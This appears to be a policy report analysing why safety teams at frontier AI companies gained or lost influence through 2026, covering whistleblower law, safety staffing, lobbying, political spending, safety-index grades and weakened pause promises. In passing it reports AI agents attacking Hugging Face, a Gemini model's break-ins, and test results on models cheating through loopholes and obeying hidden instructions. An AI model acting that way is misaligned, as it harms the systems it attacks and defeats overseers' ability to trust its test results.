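Other employees went directly to the public. David Robinson had led the writing of safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier releases and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. On 3 October he announced his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argued that releasing models and fixing problems afterwards guarantees failures, and that these failures grow as models become more capable. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he wanted companies to plan more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

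Robinson did not need SB 53's protection, because he had left and the company could no longer fire him. OpenAI's withdrawal of its non-disparagement terms in 2024 probably made it easier for him to speak. But by leaving he gave up whatever influence he had inside, and officials already knew about the incidents he cited. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) noted that TechCrunch reported no link between his exit and the firings. He also hired a public relations firm, so he planned the publicity for his account, though this doesn't make it false.

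According to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which relays a Business Insider report, he and his colleagues were so busy developing and testing models that they had little time to change the company's culture or staffing. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside the company. This is close to the leverage argument, and it comes from someone whose reports OpenAI published with its major launches.

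The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 let employees speak up without resigning. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it, asking for government help to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang later counted 1,386 signatures including her own, and guessed that they represented 8–10% of staff at the frontier companies. That would imply a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. In 2024, the letter supporting SB 1047 had drawn a little over 100 signatures, and the current OpenAI employees who signed "A Right to Warn" had done so anonymously.

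Signing a letter carries less legal risk than disclosing a test result, because signatories reveal their opinions rather than company secrets. California also bars employers from punishing workers for political activity, which probably includes petitioning the government. Officials can't learn from the letter which tests a company skipped, but it can make it harder for executives to dismiss a worried researcher as an eccentric. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both endorsed slowing down in September, but this followed the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so the letter's effect is hard to isolate. The California Attorney General's suit against OpenAI also quotes current and former employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

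### Whether the laws have given staff more power

So far, publicity seems to have helped employees more than whistleblower law has. Publicity ended OpenAI's non-disparagement terms in 2024, when the law offered little protection. In 2026, SB 53 did not stop OpenAI from firing three well-known safety researchers, though if the company's account is true, the law was never meant to prevent such firings.

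The firings may have made other staff less willing to talk. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outside groups or raise concerns, and Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both have a dispute with OpenAI, and thezvi noted that people still at the company had not commented. But the fear is plausible, because employees could not tell from OpenAI's explanation which outside contacts could get them fired. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to abandon METR, but in November it signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors.

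Better evidence should start to appear in 2027, when California's attorney general must begin publishing annual, anonymized summaries of AI employees' reports under SB 53. A low number of reports would be ambiguous, since staff might stay silent out of either trust in their managers or fear of them. A court ruling on the October firings would show how much protection the law gives in practice. Internal records could show whether managers were already taking the law into account. If either of the two employees who warned about monitoring used OpenAI's anonymous channel, the company should have a dated report, monthly updates on its response and a summary for its directors, possibly from before July.

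## Policy and compliance staff compared with safety researchers

Binding rules for frontier companies, such as California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, mostly require documents. Lawyers, policy staff and report writers write these documents, and the requirements give safety researchers more influence only if the company needs their judgment to produce an acceptable document.

Compliance staff can report a model's size and release date with little help from researchers, but explaining why a risk is acceptable, as the EU Code requires, takes someone who has run the tests and decided what the results mean. Even then, a lawyer can write that the company "evaluated the model and found the risk acceptable" after one short conversation with the testers, and nobody will object unless an official asks for the results.

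Suppose managers expect to lose $50 million in penalties if they are unprepared for a new rule, and good paperwork alone would avert 80% of that. Safety research can save at most the other $10 million, so managers have no legal reason to accept a delay that costs $20 million. If inspectors compare the paperwork with test records, the paperwork might avert only 20% of the same $50 million. Research could then save up to $40 million, which may justify the delay.

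### Counts of safety staff

In March 2026 Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a "rough estimate" of safety staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4% of employees.

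Mentat points out that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" could cover alignment research, content moderation or policy. If 100 of the 373 people counted were moderators and policy staff, excluding them would lower the share to 2.5%. If the count instead missed 200 researchers who spend part of their time on safety, including them would raise the share to 5.2%.

Individual companies also differ widely from the average. Mentat gives about 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. That August, Anthropic moved almost as many engineers to security work within weeks, so a count can go out of date quickly.

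Total staff numbers also change quickly. OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If its safety staff stayed at 200, their share would almost halve. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $6.6 million per employee over 12 months, and $33 billion in total in the first nine months of 2026 alone, which implies more than 5,000 employees.

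An older estimate suggests that the number of safety researchers has grown. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, including those outside companies. But the post used a different method from Olson's, and a commenter thought its updated count still missed dozens of organizations. Neither estimate shows whether hiring slowed after the 2024 election.

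Another approach is to count research instead of people. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, a post on LessWrong, used a language model to sort the titles of companies' publications into safety and other work. This avoids arguments about job titles, but it measures only what companies choose to publish. The post warns against comparing Google DeepMind's index of papers with the selected posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites.

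### Counts of policy and compliance staff

Federal disclosure rules make lobbyists the easiest policy staff to count. OpenAI reported three in 2023 and 18 in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) reported that during 2024 Anthropic hired its first in-house lobbyist and OpenAI hired Chris Lehane to run policy. The growth rates look dramatic because both companies started from almost nothing.

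Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found 1,332 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The number grew by 66% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. The slowdown is consistent with the change in politics, but the high growth in 2023 may also reflect the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT's release. The count includes anyone who lobbied on AI at least once in a year, for any client, so it is a poor measure of staffing at the frontier companies.

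Compliance staff are much harder to count. No one seems to have published a tally of job postings for work on the EU AI Act or state AI laws. Epoch AI analyzed open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but its main finding was that the share of openings in sales and related work rose over a year, from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

Even a count of compliance job postings would be a poor measure of staff numbers, because one posting can lead to several hires or none, outside law firms do some of the work, and a person who writes model reports may belong to the safety team. The available numbers therefore can't show whether compliance departments grew faster than safety teams.

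### Federal lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic

Lobbying budgets are better documented. The figures below for 2023 and 2024 come from TechCrunch. OpenAI's 2025 figure comes from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, and Anthropic's comes from Quartz (2026). The 2026 totals are sums of quarterly figures from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

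| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.26 million | $0.28 million |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $0.72 million |
| 2025 | Just under $3 million | $3.1 million |
| January–September 2026 | About $3.7 million | About $5.6 million |

These sums are less exact than they look:

- Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives Anthropic $210,000 for 2023 instead of $280,000.
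- Companies can choose between two accounting methods. OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the lobbying law, while Nvidia uses one from the tax code, so Infobae warns against exact comparisons with Nvidia.
- Alphabet files through its subsidiaries. Fortune (2026) counted $4.13 million for the whole group in the first quarter of 2026, while Axios counted $2.9 million for Google.

Meta spent far more on lobbying than either company, at $26.29 million in 2025 and $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The filings cover a company's whole business, so much of Meta's spending probably concerned social media.

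OpenAI's lobbying spending grew fastest in 2024, while binding federal rules still looked plausible, and Anthropic's grew fastest in 2025, when the White House was removing them. Companies have reason to lobby in both situations, either to weaken a coming rule or to save a threatened one. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the third quarter, OpenAI discussed cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors.

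Lobbying can therefore advance what safety researchers want as well as obstruct it. It also costs too little to have diverted much money from them. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent less than 0.02% of its revenue on federal lobbying.

### Political spending in 2026

The midterm campaigns cost much more. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), wanted light federal rules in place of state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, and $100 million came from sources tied to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). OpenAI said it was independent of the network, though the company's global policy chief had reportedly helped conceive the network.

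Public First, a rival network, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. Anthropic gave its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*. Anthropic barred the group from spending either donation on elections, so the money paid for advocacy and public education. The company explained in July that "transparency alone is insufficient" given how fast models were advancing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), although the state laws it favored rely largely on transparency.

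The post-election totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Winning candidates | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

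The win rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Bores, who wrote New York's frontier-safety law, lost his congressional primary in June.

Totals also vary with what people count. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and a few wealthy individuals had given more than $180 million by September, but that figure counts donations, some of which the groups had not spent. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* puts Leading the Future's spending on primaries at $27.38 million, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) puts its spending on general-election races at $7.4 million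 by 26 October. Together these come to about $35 million, below the final $54 million. Late spending, state races and overhead could explain the gap.

Other spending falls outside both networks. Meta planned to put $65 million into two of its own groups for state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, though not specifically on AI.

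Political donations are weaker evidence of how a company treats its safety staff than their size suggests, because Brockman and the venture capitalists were not spending OpenAI's money. Employees did change one decision. After the attack on Bores, Brockman dropped a second planned donation of $25 million amid what NDTV Profit called "massive pushback" from OpenAI staff. They had more success against their president's political spending than the Superalignment team had in getting the 20% of computing power it was promised. But they acted as employees the company needed to keep happy, and no public evidence shows that a safety team led them.

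### When formal programs change conduct

An organization can also respond to a law by adopting formal policies that it does not follow in daily practice, which sociologists call symbolic compliance. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines which American industrial facilities kept their commitments to police themselves. It covers facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

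Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Facilities were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions, and less likely if they had poor compliance records. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement.

The result on surveillance supports the leverage argument, but the result on threats complicates it. A company that writes a framework under threat of a fine may do only the minimum needed to avoid it. xAI's revisions around legal deadlines could be an example. On this evidence, regular inspections would help safety staff more than a large penalty that officials rarely threaten to use.

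The comparison has limits, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions, but METR could not establish a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol even with access to the model. Officials who can't check a company's conclusions depend more on its researchers being honest and free to talk.

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programs at 708 American workplaces. Training and evaluations meant to reduce managers' bias did the least to increase the share of women and Black men in management. Programs that made particular people responsible for results had the broadest effects. If frontier AI companies are similar, making a company official responsible for a model's safety would help safety researchers more than adding another policy or training course.

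### Displacement or a legal route to executives

Compliance staff could weaken safety researchers' influence by taking over their contact with executives. A chief executive who once asked testers whether a model was safe may now ask lawyers whether the report is adequate, which is easier to answer with a yes. At OpenAI, legal and communications staff already had a say over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

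Staff who write reports don't necessarily gain power. David Robinson led report writing at OpenAI but still felt too busy to do much about the company's culture.

Compliance staff can get research findings heard by people who would otherwise ignore them. A manager can disagree with a researcher who is worried about a model, but it is much harder to dismiss a lawyer who says that releasing it would break the company's published framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI's framework seems to have worked this way when the company slowed GPT-6 Astra. At Meta, safety staff wrote the report on Muse Spark 1.1, so executives had to deal with their findings.

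The evidence that policy and compliance staff displaced safety researchers is strongest at xAI, where documents improved while the company reportedly lost its safety staff. At OpenAI and Meta, legal duties and published frameworks may have given test results more weight, though incidents and bad publicity were also pressing the companies to take those results seriously. The headcounts and budgets don't show that any frontier company cut researchers to pay for lawyers.

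A warning sent through the legal department may reach the chief executive faster, but people outside the company could find it harder to learn that he ignored it. Communications made to obtain legal advice are often privileged, so a company may be able to keep them from courts and outside evaluators. METR's team inside Anthropic, for example, has no access to privileged material.

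## Why companies in the same climate diverged

All five frontier companies faced the same presidents, Congress and federal agencies between 2023 and 2026. If their safety teams' influence had depended only on expectations of US regulation, it should have risen and fallen at about the same times at each company.

The leverage inequality makes a weaker prediction, because managers at different companies value safety work differently. Suppose a delay costs $20 million, and a new rule would cost an unprepared company $40 million, all of which the safety team could avert. If managers value safety work at $25 million for reasons unrelated to law, they accept the delay however likely the rule is. If they value it at only $5 million, they accept the delay when the chance of a rule is 50% but refuse it at 10%, by their own estimate. One company's team can therefore lose standing while another's keeps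 it. But a falling chance of regulation can't by itself give a team more standing, so the argument has difficulty explaining why one company's team gained standing while another's lost it.

| Company | Momentum period | Federal retreat | Return of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Down: Superalignment closes without the computing power OpenAI had promised | Down: OpenAI drops its promise to test fine-tuned models | Up: internal tests lead OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra |
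| Anthropic | Up: the first Responsible Scaling Policy makes safeguards a condition of launch | Down: version 3.0 removes the promise to pause | Up: Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
| Google DeepMind | Up: the company publishes its first safety framework | Down: Gemini 2.5 Pro comes out 22 days before its model card | Unknown: Google discloses break-ins by a Gemini model, but little about its response |
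| Meta | Down: Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team | Up: a new framework lets the director of alignment and risk demand more tests | Unknown: Meta discloses a delay to its Muse agent, but not who asked for it |
| xAI | Unknown: almost no public evidence | Down: a former employee says xAI let its safety team go | Unknown: no public sign of a new team |

Safety teams lost influence at four of the five companies during the federal retreat, as the leverage argument predicts. The argument fits the momentum period badly, because safety teams at two companies lost influence while binding rules looked plausible. Meta went against the prediction in both periods, with its safety teams losing influence in the momentum period and gaining it during the retreat. However, the team Meta broke up in 2023 worked largely on fairness, and the later gain is mainly formal.

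The entries also differ in seriousness. Anthropic rewrote a promise, while xAI reportedly lost the people who did the work.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition of a report card on AI companies. The institute's staff collected policies, system cards, research and news reports up to 3 June, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside reviewers then used evidence on 37 indicators to grade nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Reviewers graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

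The table shows the results for the five frontier companies, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0. The 2025 scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The first edition's grades come from United Nations University and Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*.

| Company | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
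| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta would have come fourth in July 2026 even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai had both dropped below that, so its rise is little evidence of change at the company. xAI's fall is more meaningful because its score nearly halved, but the company had also stopped answering the survey.

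Small differences in score can reflect one reviewer's opinion. If five reviewers grade an area and one raises a company's grade from D to C, the company's overall score rises by about 0.03. Three such changes would have put Meta ahead of xAI in December 2025.

The editions also differ. The first covered six companies and 42 indicators, and only four of its seven reviewers were still on the panel in 2026. The latest edition added indicators for major safety incidents and military use. Its evidence stops a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it can't show how companies responded when pressure returned.

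The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the risks of advanced AI and says it publishes the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. The indicators include whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Axios noted that several reviewers share the institute's concerns. Their views may lower every company's grade more than they change the ranking, but they could also help companies whose leaders talk about catastrophe, as Anthropic's do. Elon Musk was an early supporter of the institute, according to a news story carried by LexisNexis, but his company received a failing grade, so the panel did not obviously favor the institute's supporters.

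The institute's reliance on documents is a bigger problem for judging safety teams. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition in which a reviewer accused the company of undermining frameworks "across the board" by retreating from its promise to pause. Evidently, a longer and more precise document can get a better grade even when it commits the company to less. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and that it may undervalue safety culture.

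Tests of the models provide a partial check. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan published results on how often models cheat by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and two Anthropic models in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. These results roughly match the index. Google's fit it less well, because its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of scenarios while its Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to manipulate with hidden instructions. Gray Swan says it controls its own findings, but its co-founder Zico Kolter was the first head of the OpenAI board's independent safety committee.

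### One law, five whistleblower policies

SB 53's rule that large developers give staff an anonymous reporting channel offers a narrower test than the general climate. The Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblower policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points:

- Anthropic: 5.7
- Google: 5.6
- OpenAI: 5.4
- Meta: 4.7
- xAI: 1.0

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full policy. Of the five companies, only Anthropic scored any points for a system that lets investigators and anonymous employees exchange messages. The institute gave no points where it found no information, so xAI's score may reflect secrecy as well as a poor policy.

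Companies' conduct also differed from their written policies. Meta's policies scored nearly as well as OpenAI's, but Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a critical memoir. She faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The case did not concern frontier models, but a safety researcher at Meta could easily conclude from it that criticizing the company was risky. Companies under the same legal minimum thus still had considerable room to treat dissent differently.

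### Ownership and control

Anthropic's ownership fits its position at the top. The five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and their power to choose directors grows until they can appoint a majority. Directors chosen by the trust could accept a costly delay more easily than directors chosen by investors. However, a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement, and the trust did not prevent version 3.0 of the scaling policy. There is no publicly known case of the trustees overruling Anthropic's managers on safety.

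OpenAI's ownership explains less. In October 2025 the company completed a restructuring that left its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the shares and Microsoft with about 27%. The institute describes the foundation as still controlling the company, and the foundation kept the committee that oversees safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, described the nonprofit as giving up almost three-quarters of its control, but this equates control with shares. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, objected more persuasively that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission, which makes it harder to hold the directors to account for safety.

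Even so, ownership doesn't explain OpenAI's record, because the timing doesn't fit. The Superalignment team didn't get the computing power it was promised under the old nonprofit structure, and the company made its most expensive safety decisions after the restructuring.

Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Musk controls SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, so at both companies one person can settle a dispute between safety staff and a product team. Founder control as an explanation fits xAI, where staff who disagreed with Musk had nobody above him to turn to. It doesn't fit Google DeepMind, which scores much better than Meta or xAI even though Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. It also can't explain why Meta's framework became more detailed in 2026, since Zuckerberg had the same control before.

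xAI's legal form made little visible difference. The company registered as a benefit corporation in 2023, which committed it to having a positive effect on society. It quietly gave up that status in May 2024, the month it promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework.

### Founders' beliefs

Founders' fear of AI did not determine how companies treated safety staff. Musk, who founded xAI, has long warned about AI, yet former employees say he saw safety as a form of censorship. A founder can believe that AI is dangerous and still think that a safety team is useless, or that the real danger is a rival's model.

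Anthropic fits better because its founders built the company around safety research. Dario Amodei has also continued to commit it to measures that its rivals have not adopted. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, by early December he had published a second essay on slowing down, which proposed legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken alone.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause, but reviewers for the institute found Google "largely uncooperative on policy". DeepMind is one division of a much larger company, so his beliefs may influence DeepMind's research without deciding what Google does in Washington. At Meta, reviewers noticed a change in attitude toward the risks of advanced AI after the company reorganized its leadership. New executives are a more plausible cause than Zuckerberg's beliefs, although California's law took effect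 at about the same time and could also have contributed.

### Customers and open models

Differences in customers may explain some of the divergence, but not all of it. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may refuse a model that leaks data or behaves unpredictably, so its managers have a commercial reason to listen to safety staff. Meta and xAI reach mostly consumers, who rarely read a system card. OpenAI also has a huge consumer business, yet two reviewers considered its risk testing the broadest of any company's. The French company Mistral sells to businesses and came last in the index.

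Mistral's explanation is that the index penalizes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need. Open release changes what a safety team can do, because the company can't monitor a model or take it back once it has been downloaded. This makes filters and monitoring much less useful and testing before release more important.

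This could help explain Meta's F in 2024, when it was known for its open Llama models. In 2026 the institute listed early access for outside evaluators as the way to study Muse Spark, which suggests Meta had kept that model closed. Meta's improvement may therefore reflect a change in its product as well as in its safety work. Open release can't explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI, because xAI scored far below Anthropic even with closed models.

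### Government contracts and European law

Military work does little to distinguish the companies. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta dropped earlier bans on military use, and xAI also sought defense work. Anthropic kept two limits on military use and lost government business over them, which counts against the idea that wanting contracts weakens safety commitments. Google's Pentagon deal fits that idea better.

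The government also treated the companies differently, which casts doubt on the assumption that they shared a climate. It labeled only Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend its Fable 5 model days after release, citing national security. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* dates the related ban on giving foreigners access to Mythos from 12 to 30 June. During the federal retreat, Anthropic's managers may have expected more trouble from Washington than Meta's managers did, for reasons other than insufficient testing.

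European law explains little of the difference between the companies, since the AI Act binds all five. xAI accepted the Code of Practice's safety chapter and its score fell, while Meta refused to sign and its score rose. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed the industry's poor showing on a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). Mistral doesn't fit that explanation well, since it is based in the EU and came last. In his defense, the Commission could not fine anyone until two months after the index's evidence cutoff.

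No single explanation fits all five companies. The plausible explanations are the founders' commitment and the trust at Anthropic; Musk's personal control at xAI; and new leadership and a new product line at Meta. OpenAI changed direction more often than its ownership, founders or customers changed, so incidents and competition are more likely explanations there.

### Weaker promises to pause

The companies also moved together in some ways. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that all five had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025. The companies later added detail to these frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause.

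In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. But they wanted several companies, in countries including China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and neither promised to go first.

Regulation could be a shared cause, since most of the weakening happened while the federal government was pulling back from regulation, and none of the remaining laws set a common point at which companies had to stop.

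Other shared causes also fit the evidence. The frameworks include exceptions for when rivals are less careful, which suggests that competition played a part. A promise to stop at a dangerous threshold is easy to keep while models are far from it and gets harder as they approach, whoever is president.

Companies may also have copied one another, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted their exceptions for rivals within six months of Anthropic's. Anthropic published its exception two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Only drafts from before the veto could show whether the company had already decided on it.

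## Separating regulation from competition and capital

At least five changes could explain why safety teams lose standing, and they affect the leverage inequality in different ways. Weaker regulation lowers *p*, the probability managers assign to a binding rule. Stronger competition and dependence on investors who want growth both raise *c*, the cost of a delay. An internal conflict can drive out the executive who valued the team's work. Changes in the models can make an old promise much more expensive to keep.

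| Explanation | When standing should fall | Which companies should move | Reasons managers should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker regulation | From mid-2024, as a federal rule becomes less likely | All five, but least where leaders value safety for its own sake | No law requires the work |
| Stronger competition | When a rival catches up | Companies that are losing a lead or trying to regain one | Rivals won't wait |
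| Dependence on capital | Before a funding round or share sale | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI more than Google and Meta, which have large profits | The company needs focus and growth |
| Internal conflict | After a dispute or the loss of a senior ally | One company at a time | Trust, conduct or management |
| Changes in the models | As models approach a threshold that would stop a launch | Companies with the most capable models | Thresholds are unclear and tests no longer settle the question |

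Incidents belong with changes in the models but should raise standing, because they show managers that the testers had a point.

### A faster race

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models, for about a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. A three-week delay for tests would use up 6% of a year-long lead but 43% of a seven-week one. (A company that replaces its own model can stay ahead for longer than seven weeks.)

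The best models also began to improve faster. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, estimates that they gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Both changes started at least seven months before Trump won the presidency, so a company that gave its testers less time in 2025 than in 2023 may have been reacting to competition rather than to the election.

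January 2025 is especially hard to interpret because Trump revoked Biden's order on the 20th, the same day the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. American developers still led, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. But managers also care about how long their lead will last, and OpenAI cited DeepSeek when it asked the White House for relief from state laws that March. Comparing companies' conduct before and after 20 January therefore can't separate the effect of the revocation from the effect of R1.

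### Revenue, valuations and share sales

The companies were also growing extremely fast. The revenue figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. OpenAI's March 2026 valuation comes from ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026), and Anthropic's valuations come from two 2026 Observer articles, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* and *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO*. US rules require a company to have its annual accounts audited before it sells shares to the public, but its part-year accounts can be unaudited.

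| Date | Revenue or valuation | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic's revenue is $41 million | Annual accounts |
| November 2023 | A planned share sale values OpenAI at about $86 billion | Investors' price |
| 2024 | Anthropic's revenue is $386 million | Annual accounts |
| October 2024 | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion | Investors' price |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI's revenue reaches $1 billion a quarter | Company statement, unaudited |
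| 2025 | Anthropic's revenue is $4.59 billion | Annual accounts |
| March 2026 | OpenAI's revenue reaches $2 billion a month, and its valuation is $852 billion | Company statements, unaudited |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's valuation is $965 billion | Investors' price |
| January–September 2026 | Anthropic's revenue is $33.2 billion | Company accounts, unaudited |
| October 2026 | OpenAI tells investors its annualized revenue is $50 billion | Press report, unaudited |
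| November 2026 | Anthropic sells shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion | Offer price |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not directly comparable because Anthropic counts the full value of some sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, Anthropic's method would count $100 and OpenAI's would count $80. Annualized revenue is also projected from a short period. Valuations are even less precise. In October 2026, some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

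Anthropic's revenue averaged about $0.8 million a week in 2023 and about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026. A three-week delay that lost the company 5% of its sales during those weeks would have cost roughly $120,000 in 2023 and $200 million in 2026. That increase alone could have made managers less patient with testers, regardless of who was president.

OpenAI's need for capital overlapped with the political change. The terms of its October 2024 funding round put OpenAI under pressure to restructure, and in October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public purpose as well as profit. It therefore had a strong reason to please investors from a month before the election until nine months into Trump's term.

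Three of the five frontier companies were seeking money from public investors just before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share sale, and OpenAI announced its own filing a week later. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised about $75 billion that month. Even Meta, which was very profitable, wanted outside money. By late October it was trying to raise up to $95 billion in equity, Cyprus Mail reported.

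### Whether investors weaken safety teams

Anthropic's finances show how capital could work against a safety researcher. According to Observer's account of its November filing, the company had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion was due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the $68 billion Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Customers who pay by use provided 79% of its revenue, and they can cut back quickly. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash because many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

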